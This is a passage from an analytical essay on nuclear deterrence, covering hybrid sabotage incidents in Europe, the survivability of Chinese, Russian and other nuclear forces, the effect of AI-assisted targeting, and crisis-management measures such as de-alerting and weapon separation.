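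By the same reasoning, using a very small nuclear weapon crosses a line that using a very large conventional bomb does not. The conventional bomb may do more damage, but everybody can recognize the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945.

In the war in Ukraine, the most important tacit limit is NATO's border. NATO countries send Ukraine weapons but do not send their armies to fight. Russia attacks the weapons once they are in Ukraine, but has avoided openly attacking them in Poland.

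Sabotage is hard to fit into such an arrangement because it has few natural stopping points. Suppose each act does 10 per cent more harm than the one before, and the victim judges each by comparison with the last. After 25 such increases, an act does more than ten times as much harm as the first, although no single increase looked like a break with the past. Secrecy also undermines tacit limits, because each side must be able to see whether the other is keeping them. A victim that finds one hidden device may conclude that its rival has been ignoring the limit for years.

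### Cables, parcels and stray missiles

Between October 2023 and January 2025, ships damaged pipelines and cables in the Baltic Sea in four prominent incidents, apparently by dragging their anchors.

| Date | Damage | Suspected ship | What investigators or courts concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and data cables | *Newnew Polar Bear*, registered in Hong Kong | China called it an accident in a storm |
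| November 2024 | Two data cables, Lithuania to Sweden and Finland to Germany | *Yi Peng 3*, Chinese | Swedish investigators could not tell whether it was deliberate |
| December 2024 | Power cable between Finland and Estonia, and four data cables | *Eagle S*, an oil tanker carrying Russian fuel | A Helsinki court dismissed the charges in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction |
| January 2025 | Data cable between Latvia and Sweden | *Vezhen*, Bulgarian-owned | A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage |

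After the November incident, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said nobody believed that ships had cut the cables by accident. Two months later the Washington Post reported that American and European security services were leaning towards accidents as the explanation. Fishing gear and anchors damage well over a hundred undersea cables around the world every year, so an accident was plausible from the start.

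Doubt about who is responsible can paralyse a government even when it is almost certain that sabotage has taken place. Suppose each of the four incidents had an even chance of being deliberate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was deliberate is then about 94 per cent. Suppose also that the government considers punishing Russia wrongly four times as bad as letting an act of sabotage pass. It will then retaliate only for an incident that it is more than 80 per cent sure was deliberate, and none of the four meets that threshold. The 94 per cent figure is too high if the incidents shared an innocent cause, such as old ships with poorly trained crews.

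The evidence of intent is much stronger for the parcels that burst into flames in July 2024 at courier depots in Leipzig, in Birmingham and near Warsaw. The parcels, sent from Lithuania, contained incendiary devices hidden in electric massage cushions. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence and suspected the fires were a rehearsal for attacks on cargo aircraft bound for North America. Russia denied involvement. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said the Leipzig parcel would have brought down an aircraft if it had ignited in flight, and that it ignited on the ground only because the flight was late.

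A flight delay may therefore have determined whether the device burned freight in a depot or killed an aircrew and people on the ground. The legal test of scale and effects would treat these outcomes very differently, although the saboteurs would have done the same thing in both cases. They may not have known in advance whether the result would meet the test's threshold.

NATO called such incidents "hybrid", its term for hostile acts that combine military and other means and usually stay below open war. In January 2025 it began patrols called Baltic Sentry to protect the cables. Article 5 of its treaty obliges members to help one another after an "armed attack", which raises the same problem of definition as in the UN Charter. NATO has said since 2016 that it could invoke the article in response to hybrid attacks, but no member asked it to do so over the cables or the parcels.

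Missiles have caused similar arguments to anchors, though they are harder to overlook. *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, counts at least eight cases since February 2022 in which missiles or drones entered Polish airspace. Early reports blamed a Russian missile for the explosion that killed two Poles in November 2022, but it turned out to come from Ukrainian air defence. A month later a Russian Kh-55, a cruise missile built to carry a nuclear warhead, flew about 400 kilometres into Poland without one and crashed in a forest, where nobody found the wreckage until April 2023.

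On 20 November 2026, three Russian weapons landed in Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish investigators identified all three as cruise missiles, though early reports had described one as a drone. NATO called it a "grave violation" of airspace, while Poland's prime minister thought it was probably a provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). President Trump said the weapons had landed there by accident, UA.News' *Russian Missiles in Poland* reports. One landed about 22 miles from the exercises. A Swedish fighter pilot had permission to shoot down a suspected missile but held fire because he could not confirm the target in bad weather, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026). On 1 December, ABC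 News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) described the allies as still struggling to decide how to respond.

These cases support Gubrud's claim that the line can blur. Governments with good intelligence services could not agree whether an act was deliberate, and they needed a new word for acts that were neither ordinary peace nor war. But none of the incidents led to a war between Russia and NATO, probably partly because a government that isn't sure an attack took place has an excuse not to respond.

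### How Russia answered the strikes on its bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones hidden in trucks. Of all attacks so far, this one came closest to testing Russia's declared line. President Putin reportedly told Trump that Russia would have to respond, according to *The Drone That Shook the Bomb*, an opinion piece in International Policy Digest. Russia's defence ministry called the operation a terrorist attack, which avoided the question of whether it met the doctrine's conditions. A few days later, Russia attacked Kyiv with conventional drones and missiles.

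Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO, concludes that deterrence failed. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs, she writes that Ukraine tested Russia's ambiguity and found it "a cover for caution". Russia did not even follow the attack with another round of open nuclear threats. She also points to Iran's missile attacks on Israel, which most observers believe has nuclear weapons. She advises nuclear powers to spend more on protecting their bases and to stop making threats they will not carry out, because such threats either lose their force or put a leader under great pressure to act on them.

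*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* similarly argues that Russian threats in general had failed to intimidate Trump and looked hollow by late October 2025, though it accepts that they limited American aid under President Biden.

Another reading is that the nuclear threshold held. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia used nuclear threats to deter NATO from intervening directly and to limit military aid to Ukraine. NATO has not intervened directly, so the most important threat may have worked, even though Ukraine ignored the one about strategic forces. Gottemoeller herself accepts that traditional deterrence still operates between Russia and NATO. Schelling's most conspicuous limit, the one against using nuclear weapons, also held, since Ukraine and Russia both used conventional weapons.

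The threshold for a nuclear response may also have been higher than many readers of the doctrine thought. Gottemoeller takes Russia to have said that any attack on its strategic assets could provoke a nuclear response, but clause 19(c) covers only damage that would disrupt Russia's ability to respond. Losing about ten bombers did not do that, because Russia still had its missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines. Its expected losses from waiting had hardly changed. Clause 19(e) did not clearly apply either, because the drones took off inside Russia rather than flying across the border.

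This last reading fits the text best and also fits Russia's earlier behaviour. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022 and the Armavir radar in 2024, and Russia had not used nuclear weapons either time. But we can't rule out that Russian leaders thought the attack met their conditions and were afraid to act, since we would expect the same outcome either way.

The two explanations differ on what would happen after a much larger attack. If Russian threats are empty, Ukraine or its supporters could help to destroy half of Russia's missile submarines and still expect only a conventional response. If the threshold is real but higher than people assumed, the attacker will learn to go further after each successful strike, until one crosses it. Ukraine's supporters still disagree about how much to worry. In November 2026 Colby suggested that strikes deep inside Russia,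 particularly on civilian infrastructure, could encourage the Kremlin to escalate. The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, replied that they were "buying time and saving lives", according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Our Obligation'* (2026).

The case is of limited use for Gubrud's argument because Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting openly for more than three years, so the hidden drones could not turn a confrontation into a war. The attack shows that a nuclear power can absorb a covert blow to its nuclear force from a weaker, non-nuclear enemy. Russia would have had much more to fear if the trucks had belonged to the United States and the United States and Russia had been at peace.

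### Secrets that enemies keep together

Gubrud noted that the Cold War included "covert warfare" but that the nuclear rivals stayed out of open combat. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson explains how secrecy may have helped. He argues that a government that detects a rival's covert fighting often chooses not to expose it, so both sides know what is happening but keep it from the public to limit the war.

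His best-known case is again Korea. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in jets with Chinese or North Korean markings. Their commanders kept them away from areas where the enemy could capture them and told them to speak Korean or Chinese on the radio, but the pilots tended to forget this in combat. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian and knew who they were. The US government kept quiet because an angry public might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union. The two nuclear powers shot at each other for more than two years without either having to treat it as a war between them.

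The strongest reply to Gubrud is that a blurred line can give leaders room to stop. If no one has admitted to an act, the victim can ignore it or answer it quietly, and the other side can back down without public humiliation. The parcel plot is a partial example. According to press reports, President Biden's advisers privately warned senior Russian officials about it before the full extent of American suspicions became public.

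But the arrangement depends on both sides knowing what is going on, and with hidden devices they may not. In Korea the two air forces met almost daily, and each could see that the other was keeping the fighting within limits. A country cannot see such restraint in a program it has not yet discovered in its network.

Both governments also have to want to keep an attack quiet and be able to do so. Ukraine published video of the burning bombers because the publicity was useful, and bystanders filmed the drones rising from the trucks. Private satellite companies can photograph a damaged base within a day. If an incendiary parcel had brought down an aircraft over a city, no government could have kept quiet for long.

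The collusion would be most likely to fail if one side attacked the other's nuclear command system. American leaders could safely say nothing about the Soviet pilots because they did not threaten the American ability to retaliate. A president who learns that a rival may be able to stop his missiles from launching takes a much greater risk by waiting. Even if he says nothing in public, his precautions may alarm the rival, who won't know what prompted them.

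## Whether a state can still count on striking back

A state can count on striking back if some of its weapons would survive an attack, an order would reach the crews, and enough warheads would get through the enemy's defences. Both governments must also believe this, so that the enemy is deterred from attacking and the state can wait when an alarm sounds.

The number of warheads that reach their targets depends on how many missiles survive, multiplied by the share that work and the share that get past the enemy's defences. Suppose a country has 100 single-warhead missiles and 20 survive an attack. If nine in ten of those work and defences stop a quarter of the warheads, 13 or 14 reach their targets. If the attacker gets better at finding missiles and only 10 survive, about seven warheads do. If the launch order is never sent, no warheads reach their targets, even if many missiles survive.

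### A hundred launchers

Suppose country A attacks country B's 100 missile launchers and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

The chance that B cannot retaliate rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.006) if there is also a 10 per cent chance that one hidden fault stops all the launchers. Such a fault could be a flaw in software they share or sabotage of the link that carries their orders.

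| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors of the attack | Chance that B cannot retaliate, no shared fault | Chance that B cannot retaliate, 10% risk of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | Practically zero | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 10% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 43% |

Until A's search is almost perfect, nearly all of B's risk comes from the shared fault. A government that worries only about satellites and drones could therefore miss the greater danger, which may lie in its own equipment.

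China seems to have had a fault of this kind. According to American intelligence reports from early 2024, corruption had left China with missile silos whose lids did not work well enough for an effective launch. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes satellite images from that spring showing covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably during repairs. If the reports were right, dishonest contractors had disabled part of China's missile force without any enemy action.

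States usually guard against such faults by keeping different kinds of weapons. If B has two forces, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of a crippling fault, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But if both forces wait for orders from the same command system, and that system has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that neither can strike back is about 6 per cent.

For A, the 10.5 per cent means an 89.5 per cent chance of facing some retaliation, which should deter almost anybody. The exception is an attacker that planted the fault itself and is confident it will work. In that case, B might still put the risk of failure at 10 per cent while A puts it far higher.

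### Silos

Satellites can photograph silos during construction, so an attacker knows where they are, and the owner relies on concrete and steel to protect them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that destroying a silo takes an almost direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Silos also react faster than other launchers, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

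The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that improved accuracy has eroded the protection that hardening gives missile silos. By their calculation, an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine missiles, the figure rose from 9 to 80 per cent. The improvement came mostly from better guidance and owed little to AI. If two warheads with an 80 per cent chance each were aimed at every silo, and they failed independently, about four silos in 100 would survive.

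AI could still help an attacker find out which silos contain missiles. China has built 320 silos in three northern desert fields, each about three kilometres from the next, and the Pentagon thinks that more than 100 are loaded. Suppose exactly 100 are, and an attacker has 320 warheads, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that cannot tell which silos are loaded sends one warhead to each of the 320, and about 20 missiles survive. Knowing which are loaded would let it send three warheads to each of those, and fewer than one missile would survive on average.

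Kristensen and colleagues studied images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign that many of the silos had been loaded with missiles. That doesn't prove the silos are empty, and American intelligence may have better evidence. But as long as an attacker is unsure which silos are loaded, any empty ones work as very expensive decoys.

### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries and fires a missile. It is easy to destroy once found, so its safety depends on moving and hiding.

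In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed launcher kill. Controllers directed aircraft to a launch site 42 times, but crews saw a target well enough to release weapons only eight times.

Sensors have improved greatly since then. Lieber and Press argued that radar satellites, drones and other sensors were making mobile forces much easier to find, especially in a small country such as North Korea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how AI might also help by combining data from many sources fast enough to track launchers almost continuously. He doubts this would be enough, because the attacker also has to send each position to a weapon, and the launcher moves while the weapon is on its way.

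A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour. If a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, an attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover that area. The attacker needs about five warheads if ten minutes have passed, and little more than one if five minutes have passed. Trucks are easier to destroy if they must keep to a few roads and harder to destroy if they can reach a tunnel.

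The attacker also has to know where all the launchers are at the same moment. Suppose there are 100 launchers, and the attacker's sensors lose each one every 20 hours on average and take two hours to find it again. About nine launchers would then be missing on average, and the chance of having all 100 in view at once would be less than 1 in 10,000. If better software cut the search to 12 minutes, about one would be missing on average, and the chance of seeing all 100 would rise to about 37 per cent. However, a shared cause, such as a storm or a jammed satellite, could also help the defender by hiding many launchers at once.

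Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not prevent all retaliation from Chinese launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. But a launcher has to come out to fire. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that China fears an American force that can strike as soon as a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese news report.

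### Submarines

Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that an advanced arms race would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident missile submarine, once self-copying factories had filled the sea with tiny sensors. His argument applies only to waters where the submarine's owner cannot keep the sensors out.

Without such factories, the number of sensors needed is a serious obstacle. A sensor that can detect a quiet submarine five kilometres away covers about 80 square kilometres. Covering a million square kilometres of ocean, a small part of the Atlantic, would then take nearly 13,000 sensors. With a range of one kilometre, it would take more than 300,000.

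A sensor barrier is much cheaper. Horowitz mentions the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which total roughly 1,000 kilometres. About 100 sensors with a five-kilometre range could cover them. But the barrier would only show that a submarine had passed. Three days later, a submarine travelling at ten kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 800,000 square kilometres beyond it, so something would have to follow the submarine.

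Underwater drones are the obvious candidate for tracking submarines. Horowitz points out that their small size limits their power, and that communication is difficult underwater. A drone would also have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, which requires better batteries and software. AI may help most with picking out the faint sound of a submarine in recordings full of ships, waves and whales. The US Office of Naval Research has collected ocean data to train software to track submarines better than people can.

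A country whose submarines are being hunted can also attack the sensors. Chinese experts believe that the American undersea surveillance system has several weaknesses, according to a US naval professor whose analysis Military Times reported. Attacking the sensors could protect Chinese submarines, but in a crisis Washington might take it as the start of a war.

Submarines remain the hardest weapons to find, but some countries have very few at sea. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol. If an enemy followed it from port, the others would not help much, because they would be in harbour. An enemy with a 70 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would destroy both of two at sea 49 per cent of the time, but all of five only 17 per cent of the time.

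### The order and the defences

Orders are the most likely source of a shared failure. China's command is highly centralized under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads away from the missiles, many of them in a hardened complex in the Qinling mountains. Storing them separately makes an unauthorized or accidental launch less likely, but special units must deliver and fit many of the warheads before China can retaliate. An attack on the storage sites or on transport could leave surviving missiles without warheads. China would probably have time to fit them during a crisis, since a nuclear attack without any warning signs is unlikely.

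Submarines have a different problem, because ordinary radio does not reach them underwater. They receive orders at very low frequencies from a few large land stations or from aircraft that trail long antennas. As a backup that needs no radio, each British prime minister writes a letter that is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine. The commander opens it if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. This preserves Britain's ability to retaliate if its command system fails, but the commander must judge whether the silence is due to an attack or a fault in his equipment.

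Intrusions into command systems could cause a shared failure in peacetime. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese analysts think AI makes it easier for adversaries to find weaknesses in nuclear infrastructure and disrupt it. Autonomous programs could search a network for flaws and change their own code to avoid detection. These are again expectations about what AI might do.

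Even a thin missile defence may stop retaliation that a first strike has weakened. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. If it fires four at each warhead, it can engage 11. If each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one of five incoming warheads gets through is about 28 per cent. If 20 come, the defence has no interceptors left for nine of them. A first strike that destroys 15 warheads can therefore matter far more to the attacker if the other side started with 20 than if it started with 200.

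If each of the five warheads travels with four decoy balloons that the radar cannot distinguish from it, the defence faces 25 targets and can engage fewer than half of them. This helps to explain why China cares about penetrating defences as well as hiding missiles.

### Stopping a missile before launch

Another way to disarm a rival is to stop its missiles just before launch, by striking the launchers or sabotaging the missiles. American officials call this "left of launch" because it falls to the left of the launch on a timeline.

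*Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes secret American research on AI to help anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The public details do not show whether the software works. Even accurate software would leave an attacker with a dilemma, because crews raise missiles in exercises as well as in war. An attacker who waits for proof of a launch may wait too long, and one who doesn't may start a war over an exercise.

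Sabotage is more likely to stop many missiles at once. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. The Musudan, a medium-range missile, had failed in seven of its eight flight tests in 2016. If half of all early tests of such a missile would fail without sabotage, seven or more failures in eight would happen by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent failure rate, they would happen about a quarter of the time. Engineers disagree about which rate is more realistic for a new design that a poor country tests in a hurry.

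North Korea then successfully flew other missiles with a different engine in 2017, including its first intercontinental missiles. If sabotage caused the Musudan failures, it delayed North Korea by about a year. A state that tests its weapons often can discover a fault and fix it, but it has fewer chances to notice one in a missile that sits in a silo for ten years.

### The cost of one error

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make the case for continued deterrence in their Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They accept that AI will make some nuclear forces easier to find. But they argue that an attacker would have to defeat silos, mobile launchers and submarines almost simultaneously, with systems it could never fully test against the real enemy, while the enemy kept improving its decoys, jammers and hiding places.

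The strongest part of this case is the harm an attacker would suffer if its strike failed. If A wanted to be 99 per cent sure of destroying all of B's 100 launchers, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Very few machines are this reliable in war. Missile defence loosens the requirement, but an attacker that relies on it has to trust two untested systems. Deception makes the attacker's task harder still, as Geist argued about the fog of war.

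Horowitz likewise stresses how many things could go wrong, though he adds that the danger would increase if AI, batteries and communications advanced faster than most experts expect. Gubrud himself thought it implausible that any country would gain a lead large enough to disarm a major nuclear rival, but he expected the fear of such a lead to drive an arms race anyway.

The two sides of this dispute are partly thinking of different countries. Lieber and Press's case is strongest for a rival with a few dozen missiles and poor air defences, such as North Korea, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani's is strongest for the United States and Russia. Nothing publicly known suggests that anyone could disarm either of them. China lies in between, but its tunnels, submarines and hundreds of silos have been making it harder to disarm.

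### What Chinese researchers fear

For an article published on 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons and interviewed experts and former American officials. The main fear, as Stanciuc (2026) summarizes it in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate.

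Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing described a scenario in which AI cuts the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) rightly stresses that the review reports fears and forecasts, does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, and contains no official statement from Beijing.

It is also unclear what the 90 seconds would achieve. If the United States were responding to an attack, deciding that fast would mean acting before radar could confirm it.

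If the United States attacked first, the important interval would be the time between sighting a launcher and hitting it. Suppose the decision takes 15 to 30 minutes and the missile flies for another 15. By the earlier calculation, an attacker needs 45 to 100 warheads for each moving truck. With a 90-second decision, it needs about 13, which is far fewer but still too many to make destroying 100 trucks feasible. The calculation is also somewhat artificial, since a president would approve the whole attack in advance rather than decide on each launcher.

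Software could save time without making any decisions. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Times that China has to consider whether AI-supported reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence could together weaken its ability to retaliate. Researchers have also studied how AI could help China's ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information throughout the chain of command, a danger that would remain even if every missile survived.

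More than 100 studies are good evidence that Chinese specialists take the problem seriously, but they don't show how likely an American disarming strike is to succeed. Military researchers everywhere have reasons to emphasize threats, and China's leaders may not share their view. But if those leaders believed that most of their missiles were vulnerable, they would have more reason to launch early in a crisis, even if they were wrong.

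### More silos, submarines and warheads

China is making its forces larger and harder to destroy.

| Measure | Extent | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | 320 for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields; 30 for liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains | How many contain missiles |
| Submarines | More of the current class and a new class under construction; the longer-range JL-3 missile | Whether submarines on patrol carry warheads |
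| Warheads | About 620; the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030 | How fast production will grow |
| Early warning | Probably five satellites by early 2025 | Whether China plans to launch on warning |

The silos make an attack harder even if many are empty. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. Kristensen and colleagues add that the fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

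On 6 July 2026 China fired what was probably a JL-2 missile from a submarine into the Pacific, more than 7,200 kilometres away. From waters near China, that range covers Alaska and Hawaii but not the contiguous United States. The Pentagon thinks the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on patrol. With a longer-range missile, a submarine can hide in a larger area of ocean or stay closer to home, where the Chinese navy can protect it.

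Estimates of China's warhead stockpile are uncertain. The Pentagon said that the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce that figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Arms Control Association reports that China again promised in a November 2025 policy paper to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, although American intelligence estimated that about a third of the new silos held missiles. China has never defined this minimum. If nuclear forces are becoming less likely to survive a first strike, a government could honestly conclude that the minimum it needs has risen.

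AI cannot be the original reason for this expansion. UDN dates the decision to about ten years ago, and work on the silo fields began in March 2020, well before most of the AI systems that now worry Chinese researchers. But fear of AI could keep the expansion going. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the Times suggested this fear may make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

A larger Chinese force worries Washington, but it could make a crisis safer. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders who were less concerned about survival might be less likely to overreact. Schelling earlier made the same point about the value of a secure enemy. The effect depends on how China uses the force. During an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an imaginary strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead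 of the usual evacuation. The report on the exercise did not say whether the unit had nuclear missiles, but if nuclear units train this way, a larger force may not make China more willing to wait before launching.

### Do unsure states take greater risks?

Horowitz argues that how confident a state is that it can strike back will largely determine how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. A confident state gains little from an unreliable system and can wait until the technology is safe, while a state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of an attack may accept the risk of accidents in return for speed.

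A state's incentive to automate retaliation depends on how likely its leaders think an attack is, and how likely an attack would be to kill them before they could order a response. Suppose leaders in a crisis see a 5 per cent chance of attack, and an attack would have a 20 per cent chance of killing them before they could give the order. If an automatic system cut the chance of losing the retaliation from 20 per cent to 5, it would save the retaliation in 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 per cent, of crises. If it also launched by mistake in 1 per cent of crises, it would not be worth having, because mistaken launches would outnumber the retaliations it saved. If the leaders' chance of being killed first were only 2 per cent, the benefit would be about a tenth as large. But if frightened leaders put the chance of attack at 30 per cent, they might want the system, since by their estimate it would save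 the retaliation in 4.5 per cent of crises.

The example leaves out any deterrent effect, which would strengthen the case for the system, and the possibility that the software would fail in a real attack. Automation can let a state strike back after losing its leaders, but it can also introduce a new fault shared by all its missiles.

The best evidence for Horowitz's thesis comes from Russia. In 2018 President Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. By contrast, an American general said in 2016 that the US Air Force planned to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, partly because of the plane's nuclear mission. Horowitz thinks Russia's weaker conventional forces make it more dependent on nuclear weapons early in a war.

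But Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, and its ability to strike back is hardly in doubt. Moscow has long said that it fears American missile defences, and an underwater weapon avoids them. An uncrewed weapon also does not require an automatic decision to launch, since a person could still give the order. Horowitz argues that authoritarian leaders distrust their soldiers and so may prefer machines that cannot disobey, an explanation that fits Russia equally well.

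China fits the thesis less well. Its researchers are plainly worried about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack, but it has responded mainly with more missiles, more hiding places and better warning. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Distrust of soldiers has not obviously led to automation either. Xi has purged the leadership of the Rocket Force, which runs most of China's nuclear missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him less likely to hand over warheads in peacetime. However, China can afford to build enough to overcome its vulnerability, and a poorer state may not be able to.

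Pakistan is such a state, and Horowitz names it and North Korea as countries that might be tempted to automate. It has no missile submarines on patrol, and Indian missiles could reach its command posts within minutes. In May 2025 India struck Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's main public response was to create a new rocket force with conventional missiles. There is no public evidence that it has automated any part of a nuclear launch, and in 2013 it was among the first countries to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. A frightened government can also take the older risk of giving local commanders authority to fire.

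India, which Horowitz doesn't discuss, shows that a state's confidence in its ability to strike back depends on the opponent. India has missile submarines and far more territory than Pakistan to hide launchers in, so it should be fairly sure of retaliating against Pakistan. It has less reason for confidence against China, which has more than three times as many warheads. If India adopted faster, more automated warning because of China, Pakistan would face the same system. There is no public sign of automatic launch in India either, though neither country reveals enough about its command system for outsiders to be sure.

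## Crisis management: measures that buy time or remove ambiguity

Crisis management means keeping control of a confrontation while both sides still want to avoid war. It cannot stop a government that has already decided to attack. If neither side has, a measure such as a hotline can help by lowering p, each side's estimate of the probability that the other is about to attack. A command post that can survive an attack helps by raising the value of p above which striking first looks better than waiting.

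Diplomats call many of these steps confidence-building measures. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes them as Cold War tools for rivals that shared an interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. Most of the measures require the adopter to give something up, and some are almost impossible to verify.

### Waiting before a launch

A government that gives up launch on warning no longer has to decide within minutes. If four silo missiles in 100 survived, as in the earlier example of two warheads aimed at each silo, then by waiting, the United States would lose up to 384 of its 400 silo missiles, or roughly a fifth of its deployed warheads. The attack would destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground whether or not the country waited.

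The main benefit of a promise to wait is that the country making it can no longer start a war over its own false alarm. Rivals cannot check the promise, because it changes the country's orders and leaves its missiles as they were, but the country gets this benefit even if nobody believes the promise.

Countries can lower alert levels by making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by blocking their ignition or removing their warheads. Inspectors can check these changes, and satellites may detect crews opening silos to reverse them. In a crisis, however, rivals could race to restore the alert, and the side that started first would briefly be much stronger. A country can reduce this danger by keeping some submarines at sea ready to fire and taking only its vulnerable missiles off alert.

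The best precedent for taking nuclear weapons off alert is from 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take its bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert. On 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded by taking his own bombers and about 500 missiles off alert, without a treaty. But the Cold War was ending, so both sides needed the step less than they had before. In 1994 their successors agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. This achieved little, because crews could restore the targets within minutes and neither side could verify that the other had complied.

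A command post that can survive an attack gives a leader time to wait, and a government can set one up without anyone else's agreement. From February 1961 to July 1990, the United States always had an aircraft in the air with a general aboard who could take over command of its nuclear forces. The flights used a great deal of fuel and many crews, and the arrangement depended on the general being able to reach somebody with the authority to order a launch. Moving leaders to such a post during a crisis may frighten a rival, but the rival has less reason to fear the move if it has seen it in routine exercises.

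Rivals can also look at warning data together. In the last days of 1999, Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado to watch for missile launches, in case the change of date caused errors in either side's computers. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Sharing data reveals something about how well the sensors work. In a severe crisis, officers might also suspect the other side of feeding them false data, so each country would still need its own sensors.

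### Keeping weapons apart

When opposing autonomous weapons could react to each other within seconds, keeping them farther apart gives people time to take part in the decision. Faster weapons require more distance.

| Weapon | Speed, metres per second | Distance that gives one minute | Distance that gives five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 40 | 2.4 km | 12 km |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 250 | 15 km | 75 km |
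| Supersonic missile | 1,000 | 60 km | 300 km |

Two navies could keep their drones 12 kilometres apart in the Taiwan Strait, and each side could check the distance with radar. But the strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, too narrow for any separation rule to give them five minutes' warning of a supersonic missile. Separation would mostly burden the side that wants to watch its rival closely, or that would have to leave waters it claims.

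In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement doesn't set one. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review complaints.

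The agreement is widely considered a success. Serious incidents became rarer, and the two fleets avoided a major collision in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, even though they were very close together. But the agreement did not settle political disputes. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

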